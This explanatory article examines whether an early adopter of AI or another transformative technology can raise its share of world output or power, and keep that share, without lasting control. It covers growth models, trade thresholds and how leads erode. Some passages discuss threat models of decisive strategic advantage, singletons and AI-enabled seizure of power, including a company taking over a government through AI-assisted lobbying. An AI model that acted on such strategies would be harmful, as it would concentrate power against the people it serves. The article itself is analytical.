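# Whether a First Mover's Gain in Its Share of the World Depends on Keeping Control

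## The question, and what "share", "control" and "temporary" mean

A first mover is the person, firm, state or population that adopts a new technology, or a new way of growing, before others. The first farmers were first movers, and so was Britain in the Industrial Revolution. Moving first can bring a much larger share of the world's people, output, land or military power. Business scholars have long studied such gains among firms. Since the 2000s, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over how much would go to whoever first builds machines that can do most human work.

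A first mover might gain a great deal, lose its lead, and still come out ahead. These arguments commonly assume instead that the gain depends on control, so that either the first mover reaches a position rivals cannot reverse (lasting dominance), or competition takes back the winnings and being first did not matter much. Whether an actor can lose its lead and still come out ahead depends partly on facts about technology and history, and partly on what counts as a gain.

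### One rise and fall, counted three ways

Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, adopts a new technology before anyone else, rises to 70%, and falls back to 25% as others catch up. The first two figures are based on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The essay considers what would happen if AI did for the United States what industry did for Britain, whose share of world GDP rose eightfold by the essay's estimate. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so the ratio of its output to everyone else's is 1 to 3. Multiplying the American side by eight makes the ratio 8 to 3, which gives the United States about 73% of the total. The fall back to 25% is an assumption added for this example.

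How much this country gained from its starting share of 25% depends on which later share is used. It gained 45 percentage points if we use its peak share, the largest share it ever reached, which was 70%. It gained nothing if we use its retained share, the share it still holds long after its lead has gone, because that is also 25%.

Accumulated control, the share added up over time, gives a third answer. The gain is the amount above what the country would have accumulated by staying at 25%. Suppose its share rises in a straight line for ten years, stays at its peak for ten and falls back in a straight line over twenty. The country is then ahead of its old share by an average of 22.5 points during the rise, 45 points at the peak and an average of 22.5 points during the decline. Multiplied by the years, that gives 225 + 450 + 450 = 1,125 point-years. If world output stays constant, this equals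 about eleven years of the whole world's production, beyond the country's usual quarter.

World output would change during a technological transition, so a more careful sum weights each year by the size of the world economy. The sum also assumes that the country controls what it produces. The starting share may be the wrong baseline, too. If the country would have fallen to 10% had a rival moved first, then ending at 25% is a gain of 15 points, even though its share is no higher than at the start. A share also differs from an amount. If the world economy grows tenfold, a country that keeps a quarter of it has ten times as much output as before.

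After the peak, the share can return to its old level, settle between that level and the peak, stay at the peak permanently, or fall below its old level. In the table, all four patterns have the same rise and ten years at the peak, and any decline takes twenty years. The totals cover a century with constant world output.

| After the peak of 70% | Share in year 100 | Retained gain, in points | Accumulated gain, in years of world output |
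|---|---|---|---|
| Full return | 25% | 0 | 11.25 |
| Partial retention | 40% | 15 | 21.75 |
| Permanence | 70% | 45 | 42.75 |
| Fall below the start | 15% | −10 | 4.25 |

The country in the last row ends the century in a worse position than it started, but is still ahead on the total. At a deficit of ten points a year, its surplus runs out about 42 years later, or sooner if the world economy is growing and later years count for more. So whether the country comes out ahead can depend on how many years are counted.

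"Temporary" can describe a lead, a share or control, and each can end at a different time. A lead is how far the first mover is ahead in time, capability or growth rate. If a country's growth slows to the same pace as everyone else's, it has lost its lead in growth, but its share stays the same until the others grow faster. It may also still own things after it can no longer dictate terms to others.

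Whether the gain depends on keeping control is therefore three questions. The first is whether an actor can gain a large share without lasting dominance. This concerns the peak, and one clear case of a high peak followed by a decline would be enough to show that it can. The second is whether keeping part of the gain requires keeping control, which depends mainly on whether land, capital and legal claims outlast the power that won them. The third is whether a gain that is wholly lost still matters. That depends on the accumulated total, but also on a judgement about value, since eleven years of the world's output can go into consumption, into a war or into something that lasts. Answering yes to the first question leaves the other two open.

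### A share of what, and control by whom

An actor's share of the world can rise on one measure while falling on another. In *History of Transition Inequality*, a 2008 blog post comparing the farming and industrial transitions, the economist Robin Hanson put Western Europe, which pioneered industry, at about 18% of world population in 1500 and about 4% today. Its people gained more in GDP terms.

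Such splits have ordinary causes. Population changes through births, deaths and migration, which respond slowly to a new technique and may respond in the wrong direction. Output can multiply within a generation if productivity does. Capital can be located in one country and owned by people in another. The total amount of land is nearly fixed, so a holder can increase its share only by acquiring land from someone else or claiming land that nobody yet holds. Military power depends on how much a state chooses to spend and on what its weapons can do, and a single invention can shift it while output hardly changes.

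The same is true of firms on a smaller scale. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery surveyed research on pioneering companies and advised scholars to look at profits as well as market share. Pioneers bear start-up costs that followers avoid, so a firm can have most of a market and still make little profit.

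AI could make the measures diverge much further. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour once AI labour far exceeded human labour. But if the company began with $1 trillion of physical capital, a figure the essay calls generous, it would own only 0.25% of the world's stock, which is worth about $400 trillion. In a second scenario, American AI systems tell German workers in German factories how to build new robots. The robots count as German output, but national output figures would not show who profits from them. If a single American firm sells the instructions, it may take most of the profit, but if several firms compete, the German owners may take it.

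An owner's share of the world's wealth can change even if their holdings don't, because the share depends on prices. In a comment on a 2014 post about Bostrom's work, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90% if the world suddenly came to value its assets above everything else, though he thought this unlikely. He also distinguished owning from controlling. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing other people's. Control means the power to decide how resources are used. A factory's legal owner has that power only as long as someone able to use force respects the title.

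### World domination and a larger share

The debate about AI often uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an actor has such an advantage when its technological and other advantages suffice for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today.

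The other, older term is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. So could a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, or a set of values on which all advanced cultures converge. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

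Bostrom counts a decisive technological lead as one route to a singleton, because the leader could use it to stop others from catching up. Once formed, a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if its surveillance and other security technologies were good enough, which would make the leader's dominance permanent.

Neither definition mentions a share of anything. A world republic founded by treaty would be a singleton even if no country's portion of output had changed. Conversely, a country with 70% of world output could not dominate rivals whose nuclear weapons could destroy it. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough to subjugate a weaker state, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The essay also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants, with stone-age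 tools, have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is weak evidence because outsiders have little to gain there, which the essay concedes matters. The wars are better evidence, because the United States failed to get the governments it wanted even though it remained the world's largest economy throughout.

Being able to dominate is also different from doing so. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky insisted on this distinction in an exchange with Hanson, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). A "winner-take-all" technology, in Yudkowsky's sense, tends to give one party the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not that party takes it. The option can also lapse. Early in the Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers urged a preventive war. The United States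 never launched one, and it lost the option once the Soviet Union had its own nuclear bombers and missiles. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which recounts this history, then redefines a decisive advantage as one whose holder has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt all rivals' progress towards stronger technology while continuing its own. An enforceable treaty for a shared AI project could give its leading countries a decisive advantage by this definition, whereas Bostrom's definition leaves willingness as a separate matter.

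"This actor can take over the world" and "this actor holds much more than before" are therefore different claims, and either can be true without the other. People in the debate often treat them as one. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 on the motion that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion (a runaway process of AI improving AI) "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards. The motion does not require the first movers to keep what they get, so an actor whose share went from 25% to 70% and back might satisfy it.

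Their written exchange had been looser. Hanson used "take over the world" for an imaginary toolmaking firm whose costs had fallen so low that it could dominate most industries. Yudkowsky used it for the first self-replicating molecule, from which all later life descends. The molecule weighed next to nothing beside the Earth's crust and has few copies left today, so it had enormous influence with a tiny share and no lasting control. Hanson expected that a nation leading in computer emulations of human brains might at most dominate the world as Britain once did. Carl Shulman, another participant, replied with a scenario in which the leading state's emulations seize the whole planet and form a singleton with that state's values. Hanson was describing a large gain that others could later erode, and Shulman a permanent one, so asking only whether somebody "takes over" misses much of their disagreement.

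More recent writing on rivalry between states tends to move from one claim to the other without arguing for the step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to develop artificial superintelligence gains unilateral military and economic dominance over everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, is that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance over those who don't". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the missing step the "Durable Lead Assumption", the belief that a temporary advantage in speed turns into a permanent position. That belief needs its own argument, and Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models one version, in which economic feedback makes an early lead widen by itself.

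All of this assumes that the first mover is a single actor, which a technology is not. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) observes that the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because they are not a strategic unit. Different parties may control different copies and use them for their own ends, which Grace considers the usual outcome for new technologies. The company that made the program might have sold versions of it to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. Its AI would in one sense have taken over the world, but the decisions would serve much of society. The same difficulty arises with blocs of countries. By Forethought's count, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world GDP, but this is one actor's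 share only to the extent that they decide together how to use it.

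## How a short lead becomes a larger share

A country whose economy grows faster than everyone else's for a few years ends up with a larger share of world output. How much larger depends on the share it started with, how much faster it grew and how long the faster growth lasted.

### Odds and growth rates

The calculation is simplest with odds. An actor's odds are its share, s, divided by everyone else's, or s/(1 − s). A country with 25% of world output has odds of one third.

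Suppose the country grows at a steady rate g and the rest of the world at a steady rate h, both compounded continuously. After t years, the country's output is e^(gt) times what it was, and the rest's is e^(ht) times what it was. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × e^((g − h)t)

The new share is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so a country that grows at 5% a year while the rest of the world grows at 2% gains as much share as one that grows at 103% while the rest grows at 100%.

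Biologists use the same formula to measure natural selection. Chevin's *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* considers a mutant strain competing with the original one. If the strains do not affect each other, how fast the mutant spreads depends on the difference between their growth rates. *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) derives an equivalent equation for a product with a constant advantage over its competitors. The product's market share then follows an S-shaped curve. A share changes slowly when it is very small or very large, and fastest in the middle. Doubling an actor's odds adds about one percentage point to a share of 1%, 17 points to a share of 50% and one point to a share of 98%.

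The formula can also predict the outcome of a contest from how each side grows alone, but only if both sides grow exponentially and do not interact. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* states this condition for two competing lines of cancer cells. Countries interact through trade and copying, so their growth rates before a transition may not reliably predict their growth rates during it.

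### Entering a faster economy early

Hanson uses the term "growth mode" for a long period of steady growth at a typical rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era. If machines with human-level intelligence brought a similar speed-up, he wrote, output would take between a week and a month to double.

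Suppose that everyone eventually moves to a faster mode along the same path, but one actor does so T years before the others. In those years its output doubles T/(new doubling time) times, while everyone else's doubles T/(old doubling time) times. Its size relative to the rest is therefore multiplied by:

2^(T/new doubling time − T/old doubling time)

Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, and its output starts doubling every year instead of every 20 years. With a three-year lead, its output doubles three times while the other countries complete 0.15 of a doubling. Its output therefore grows by a factor of 2^2.85, or about 7.2, relative to theirs, which is close to Britain's eightfold rise. The ratio of its output to theirs rises from 0.33 to 2.4, and its share of world output rises to about 71%. A one-year lead gives a factor of about 1.9 and a share of about 39%, and a 20-month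 lead is enough to reach half.

The table shows the country's share for other leads and other new doubling times. The share starts at 25% in every case, and the old doubling time is always 20 years.

| New doubling time | One-year lead | Two-year lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| 2 years | 31% | 38% | 46% |
| 1 year | 39% | 55% | 71% |
| 6 months | 56% | 83% | 95% |

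These results depend mainly on how many of the new, faster doublings fit into the lead. The old doubling time hardly affects them, because the others barely grow during the lead. If output doubled every month, as at the slow end of Hanson's range, a three-month lead would raise the first mover's share slightly more than a three-year lead with yearly doubling.

The yearly figure has some support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do. Binder used the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast such an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including making more machines. Today new factories need workers, who can't be manufactured, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they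 produce. An automated economy could reinvest far more, and would double its physical output about once a year even with 2017 production methods. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that robots could at first double their number in something like a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

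Most economists expect much less. Binder's more technical *AI industrial takeoff part 1* describes their usual view as a few percentage points of extra growth at best. Three extra points a year for three years would take a country from 25% of world output to less than 27%. Binder objects that such forecasts avoid the question by assuming that AI will not be able to do all human work. One well-known estimate put AI's contribution to US GDP at about 1% over a decade, but it essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. So the two sides mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do, and a short lead would greatly increase a country's share only if Binder is roughly right about that.

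Even then, no economy could immediately start doubling every year. *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, also by Binder, models, sector by sector, the American economy's move to full automation. At first the economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Energy output, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double the first time and roughly half as long the second.

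On those figures, a country with a three-year lead would not have doubled its output by the time the others started. Its share would still be below 38%, but it would keep rising because the others would be going through the slow early years after the leader had left that stage. If everyone follows the same path three years apart and the doubling time settles at one year, the multiplier still ends up at 7.2, so the slow start delays the gain without reducing it.

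### Keeping the share after the advantage has gone

Now suppose that the others have caught up in technology and that everyone's output doubles once a year. The growth rates are equal, so the odds stop changing. The country that moved first still produces 2.4 times as much as the rest of the world combined, which is 71% of the total. Ten years later the world economy is about a thousand times larger, and the country's share is still 71%. It has the larger share because it started building machines earlier and so has more of them, even though its machines are no better than anyone else's and it has no power over the other countries.

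A first mover can therefore lose its whole lead in growth and still keep all of its gain in share, at least in this simple case. For its share to fall from 71% back to 25%, the others' output must double 2.85 more times than its own. If their output doubled every 11 months and the former leader's every 12, this would take about 31 years. Copying the leader's technology may let the others grow at the same rate, but they must grow faster to win back any share.

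These figures measure physical output. Binder does not convert the forecast into GDP, because goods would become exponentially cheaper once machines made everything, including more machines. A country that made 71% of the world's robots might therefore earn much less than 71% of the world's income.

### When larger economies grow faster

In the cases considered so far, the leader stops gaining share once everyone reaches the same new growth rate. Under superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, the leader would go on gaining. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, thinks AGI could bring this kind of growth. An economy with AGI can turn output into more labour by building chips and robots, and the extra labour produces more output. With fixed technology, this loop gives fast growth at a constant rate, as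 in Binder's calculation. If the economy also improves its technology, each doubling of output can take less time than the one before.

Davidson illustrates the effect with a simple equation for a country's output at time t:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the country's starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.01. The units of time are arbitrary.

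| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The follower always reaches a given level of output 0.83 units of time after the leader. The leader's share rises because more and more doublings fit into that delay. Davidson gives an example in years. If one country's GDP is 50% larger than another's and both grow at today's 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a point where GDP doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader is then 128 times larger and produces over 99% of their combined output.

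This way of counting treats a larger economy as further along the same path, which is often wrong. India's economy is several times the size of Denmark's because India has far more people, not because it is decades ahead. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, similarly suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. This conversion would be more convincing for two countries that differed mainly in when they automated.

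The equation cannot hold forever. In the example, the leader's output becomes infinite at time 1.67, when the follower's has only tripled. David Roodman discusses this problem in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, noting that the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues pointed it out in 1960 using two thousand years of population figures. Christiano explains in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* that simple economic models also lead to infinite output in a finite time if technology improves as the economy grows. In practice, research would run into diminishing returns and production would run short of resources. Energy also limits growth: if a solar panel needs ten days to generate the energy used in making it, an economy powered by such panels cannot reproduce itself in less than ten days. But Christiano expects the limits to bind only very far beyond human-level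 AI, so there could be a long stretch of accelerating growth first.

The leader's share after that stretch depends on what kind of limit ends it. If the limit is on the speed of growth, the leader keeps its larger share, because the others end up growing at the same maximum rate but remain behind. If the limit is on the level of output, the leader's share falls, because it stops growing while the others continue towards the same level. Davidson expects the leader to reach the limits of technology eventually and the others to catch up, unless the leader has claimed new resources by then, for example in space.

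### Trade and the 50% threshold

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it grew on its own. When countries trade, each one's growth depends on what the whole group produces, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. Suppose every country gets AGI at once, and the United States, with 25% of world output, stops trading while the rest of the world continues to trade among themselves. With k at 0.01 again, the American share falls to about 1% by time 1.3. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output.

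A country below the threshold would struggle to bargain its way above it. If the talks failed, its share would shrink towards zero, so it could not demand much. Davidson thinks the natural deal would divide the gains from trade so that everyone's share stayed the same, and adds that the United States has not traded its way to a majority of world output in the past century. But a country with more than half of world output could refuse to trade and still pull ahead, so it could insist on terms that let it pull ahead.

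A short lead could take a country over the threshold. In the earlier example, a country that doubled its output every year while the others grew at the old rate went from 25% to 50% of world output in 20 months. On the same assumptions, China, with about 20% of world output, would need a little over two years to reach 50%. If growth became superexponential after a country crossed the threshold, and the country kept its technology to itself, its size alone would let it pull away.

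Allies could also cross the threshold together, but only barely. Forethought lists the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. The total is 50.5%, so if any one of them left, the rest would fall below half. Davidson also suggests that people might refuse to join a bloc if they foresaw that some members could later exclude the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has less to fear because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

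The 50% figure assumes that k is the same for everyone. If better technology doubled the leader's k, a third of world output would be enough, because twice the growth per unit of output would make up for being half the size of the rest of the world. If the others could grow faster at a given size by copying the leader, the threshold would be above half. Davidson regards this copying as the most serious objection to the whole argument, and concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent the copying.

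A country that stopped trading would also have to make everything it needed, which no country can do now. Chipmakers, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce more chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and its output would return to its old level in about 11 days if it doubled every week, or about 19 months if it doubled every year. Davidson thinks a country might accept this loss to gain economic dominance, or avoid an outright fall in output by withdrawing from trade gradually.

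This reply depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. Suppose the leader starts with 60% and its output falls to a third, while the others, who can still trade with one another, lose only a third of theirs. The leader then has 43% of the total, which is below the threshold. A large and varied economy usually suffers less from isolation than a small one, which favours the leader. But the country with the best AI may rely on others for the equipment that makes its chips.

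### Small teams and single companies

A country with a quarter of world output would reach half by tripling in size relative to the rest, but a small team would have to grow far more. In a guest section of Katja Grace's reading guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Without one, he argued, the team would do further research more slowly than everyone else combined and lose its lead.

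Christiano noted in the comments that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output. It would turn $1 billion a year into $10 trillion, while the world produces about $100 trillion. To match the rest of the world, the team would need a 100,000-fold increase, or nearly 17 doublings. That would require a lead of about 17 years at one doubling a year, or about 17 months at one a month.

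A reader of the guide objected that a team would not need half the world's output to gain a decisive advantage, because it could aim at a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Still, the objection shows that the 10,000-fold figure applies to economic size, and other routes to power might need less.

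A large AI company would start from a better position than Christiano's team. In Davidson's essay, a company might gain an AI monopoly by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The monopoly lasts months or years at most, and the company must acquire more physical capital than everyone else has before a rival catches up. It cannot buy that much, because even $1 trillion a year is small compared with the world's $400 trillion.

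The company would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson gives it nine months to expand its initial $1 trillion of physical capital. If this capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, or 56% of the total if the rest of the world's stock has not grown. If it doubles once a year, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of the total.

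Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI arrived. He later decided that this was the wrong moment to consider, because AI systems might first rapidly improve their own software, and the more capable systems that resulted might be able to make physical capital double much faster. He now finds the scenario more plausible, though still unlikely. A company would at least be easier to coordinate than a country, since it could refuse any sale that helped others to copy its technology. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene long before the ninth doubling, because so much industrial capacity could also produce weapons.

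## What erodes a lead

In the running example, a country with a three-year lead raised its share of world output from 25% to 71%, and would lose share only if the others then grew faster. Moving first gave it 2.85 more doublings of output than the others had. Suppose this surplus, the country's log advantage, halves every five years. The country's share then falls from 71% to about 47% after five years, 35% after ten and 27% after twenty. If its output kept doubling every year, the others' output would have to double about every nine months to halve the surplus in the first five years.

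The five-year figure is only an illustration. How fast a real lead erodes depends on how others get the technology and on whether having it lets them grow faster than the leader.

### Selling the technology

The leader often sells the technology to others. Christiano argued in Katja Grace's reading guide that small groups usually do this. A technology is more useful when more people use it, and a small group can use it only on a small scale, so the group earns more by selling or leasing it than by keeping it to itself. Larger groups then do more research with it than the inventors can, and overtake them. In wartime a sale might strengthen an enemy, so the inventors may hold back. Even then, Christiano expected allies to share technology until at most a handful of competing factions remained.

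Davidson's Forethought essay applies a similar argument to countries. AGI would make cognitive work cheap, but no single country has most of the workers, factories and raw materials needed to turn ideas into goods. If the United States led in AI, its companies would compete fiercely to sell their services abroad. Davidson therefore expects factories outside the United States to build most of the first advanced robots. Those robots would build the next generation in the same places, so production would stay spread around the world. In that case, the leading country might never get near 71% of world output, because the others would start growing quickly soon after it did.

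### Keeping the technology secret

A small group might instead keep its discoveries to itself. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a 30-year lead in the industrial era would have been enough to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

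Kokotajlo also answered the objection that the rest of the world does more research than any one project. In his simple model, each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them, and can use everything that others publish. The project with the largest hoard is ahead of every other project, even if the others together discover far more.

Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because the same kinds of people and institutions would be keeping the secrets. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Spies and entrepreneurs smuggled plans and expertise for early industrial technology out of England, but he thought a single AI project would leak less than a whole economy. A project also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars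 a year, and its parent company covered the losses. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

He later withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 130 ideas and its rival has 100, and the rival gains 10 a year. The leader is three years ahead. Later, both have gained another 900 ideas from published discoveries, and the leader has kept 30 more of its own secret. The leader is now 60 ideas ahead, twice as many as before, but the rival now gains 100 a year, so the lead is only about seven months.

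Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project hoards all its ideas. If 90% of the leading car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, as published discoveries help all projects, the distance still grows a little but the time gap shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead while progress sped up tenfold would therefore be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

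The correction also affects shares of output. In the running example, the country kept a full three-year lead while its doubling time fell from 20 years to one. If the lead had shrunk in proportion, to about eight weeks, the country's share would have risen only from 25% to about 27%.

Kokotajlo still thought that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without fighting it.

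### Blocking the spread

To keep its technology to itself, a country would have to prevent sales, copying and theft all at once, which Davidson thinks might be extremely hard. Even a hint can be enough to help others catch up. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing, and the graph made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model. Customers who pay for access to an AI model can train their own models on its answers. Spies and hackers are hard to stop, and someone abroad will eventually get hold of a new chip or robot and take it apart.

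The government would also have to forbid profitable exports. That would lower the country's GDP while raising its share of future world GDP, and its foreign customers might switch to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would object to excluding other democracies from trade and making everyone poorer, including themselves.

Davidson describes two situations in which a country might still try to keep its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and could then block any trade that spread the technology. Or the United States and its allies could extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. Companies might also instruct their AI systems not to help foreign customers copy new technologies. Davidson is unsure how strongly technology would tend to spread after AGI,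 or how hard any country would try to stop it.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the American government debated banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but has so far decided against it. But a country could gain a large share of world output by keeping its secrets only temporarily. If its output doubled every year, blocking their spread for two years would be enough to raise its share from 25% to 55%.

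### Catch-up growth

Once a technology has spread, those who were behind may grow faster than the leader, because they can adopt in a few years what the leader took decades to develop. The economist Robert Lucas built a model of the Industrial Revolution around this idea. In Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, one economy starts growing at a steady rate while the rest stagnate. The others start later, at different times, and from then on each grows at the rate

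follower's growth = α + β × ln(leader's income ÷ follower's income)

Incomes are per person, α is the leader's growth rate, and β determines how much a given income gap speeds up the follower's growth. If α is 2% a year and β is 2.5%, a country with a tenth of the leader's income grows at nearly 8%. Its growth slows towards 2% as it catches up, and it never overtakes the leader. The logarithm of the ratio between their incomes halves every 28 years. The log advantage in the running example shrinks in the same way, but with a β of about 14%.

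The model predicts that inequality between countries rises while a few countries are growing and most are not, then falls once most have started growing. Lucas (2004), in *The Industrial Revolution*, estimated that incomes in the English-speaking countries were about twice those in the poor countries of Africa and Asia in 1850, and about six times as high in 1900. Incomes in the richest countries later reached about 25 times those in the poorest. But by then South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, which were among the poorest economies in the 1950s and 60s, had reached at least a third of American living standards.

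The predicted fall came later and has been slow. Tests in the 1990s found little evidence that poor countries in general were catching up. *Converging to Convergence* repeated them with 25 more years of data and found that poor countries had been catching up since 2000, because their own growth had sped up and rich countries' growth had slowed. At the pace since 2000, halving the gap would take well over a century.

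Catch-up growth could leave a leader with a smaller share than it started with. If income per person became the same everywhere, each country's share of world output would equal its share of world population. For the United States, this would mean a fall from 25% to about 4%. Its current share is partly the result of an earlier lead.

It is less clear that followers would grow faster than the leader in an economy where machines did all the work, since copying the leader's machines would only let them match its pace. They might grow slightly faster by skipping the research. Suppose growth is proportional to investment in new machines, and the leader spends a tenth of its investment on research that followers can copy. If the leader's output doubles once a year, the followers' output doubles about 1.1 times a year, and they need about 26 years to reduce the leader's share from 71% to 25%.

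### Leapfrogging

Followers can overtake a leader if its success with one technology makes it slow to adopt the next. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models this with two countries, called Britain and America, that have equal numbers of workers and make food and manufactured goods. Workers become more productive as their country gains experience with a technology, but the improvements get smaller as the technology matures. Britain starts with far more experience in manufacturing, so it specialises in it and has higher wages. If people everywhere spend 60% of their income on manufactured goods, British wages are 1.5 times American wages.

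Then a new technology arrives. It would be better than the old one if workers had equal experience with both, but at first it is less productive than the old one is for experienced British workers, so British firms ignore it. American firms pay lower wages, so they can profit from it as long as its initial productivity is more than two-thirds of what the British achieve with the old technology. American productivity rises with experience, and if the new technology is good enough, America overtakes Britain. America then has the higher wages, so Britain may be the first to adopt the next technology.

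British firms would make the same choice even if they foresaw all this. Experience with the new technology benefits every firm in the country, so each does better by waiting for the others to bear the cost of learning. A well-informed government could avoid this problem by subsidising the technology early.

The model fits two changes of leadership. The Dutch were rich from shipping, banking and trade, and showed little interest in cotton spinning, which the poorer English took up. In 1700, Dutch GDP per person was about 50% higher than Britain's, but by 1820 Britain's was 14% higher. Britain was 27% ahead of the United States in 1870, but by 1950 the United States was more than 50% ahead. Brezis and colleagues thought Japan might be overtaking the United States in the same way, but Japan's growth stalled in the 1990s and the United States stayed ahead.

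Even in the model, leapfrogging happens only if the wage gap is large, experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one, and the new one starts out worse but ends up much better. Full automation would remove the wage gap. High land prices and congestion might then play the same role, since the paper suggests they can help poorer regions overtake richer ones within a country.

### What happens to pioneering firms

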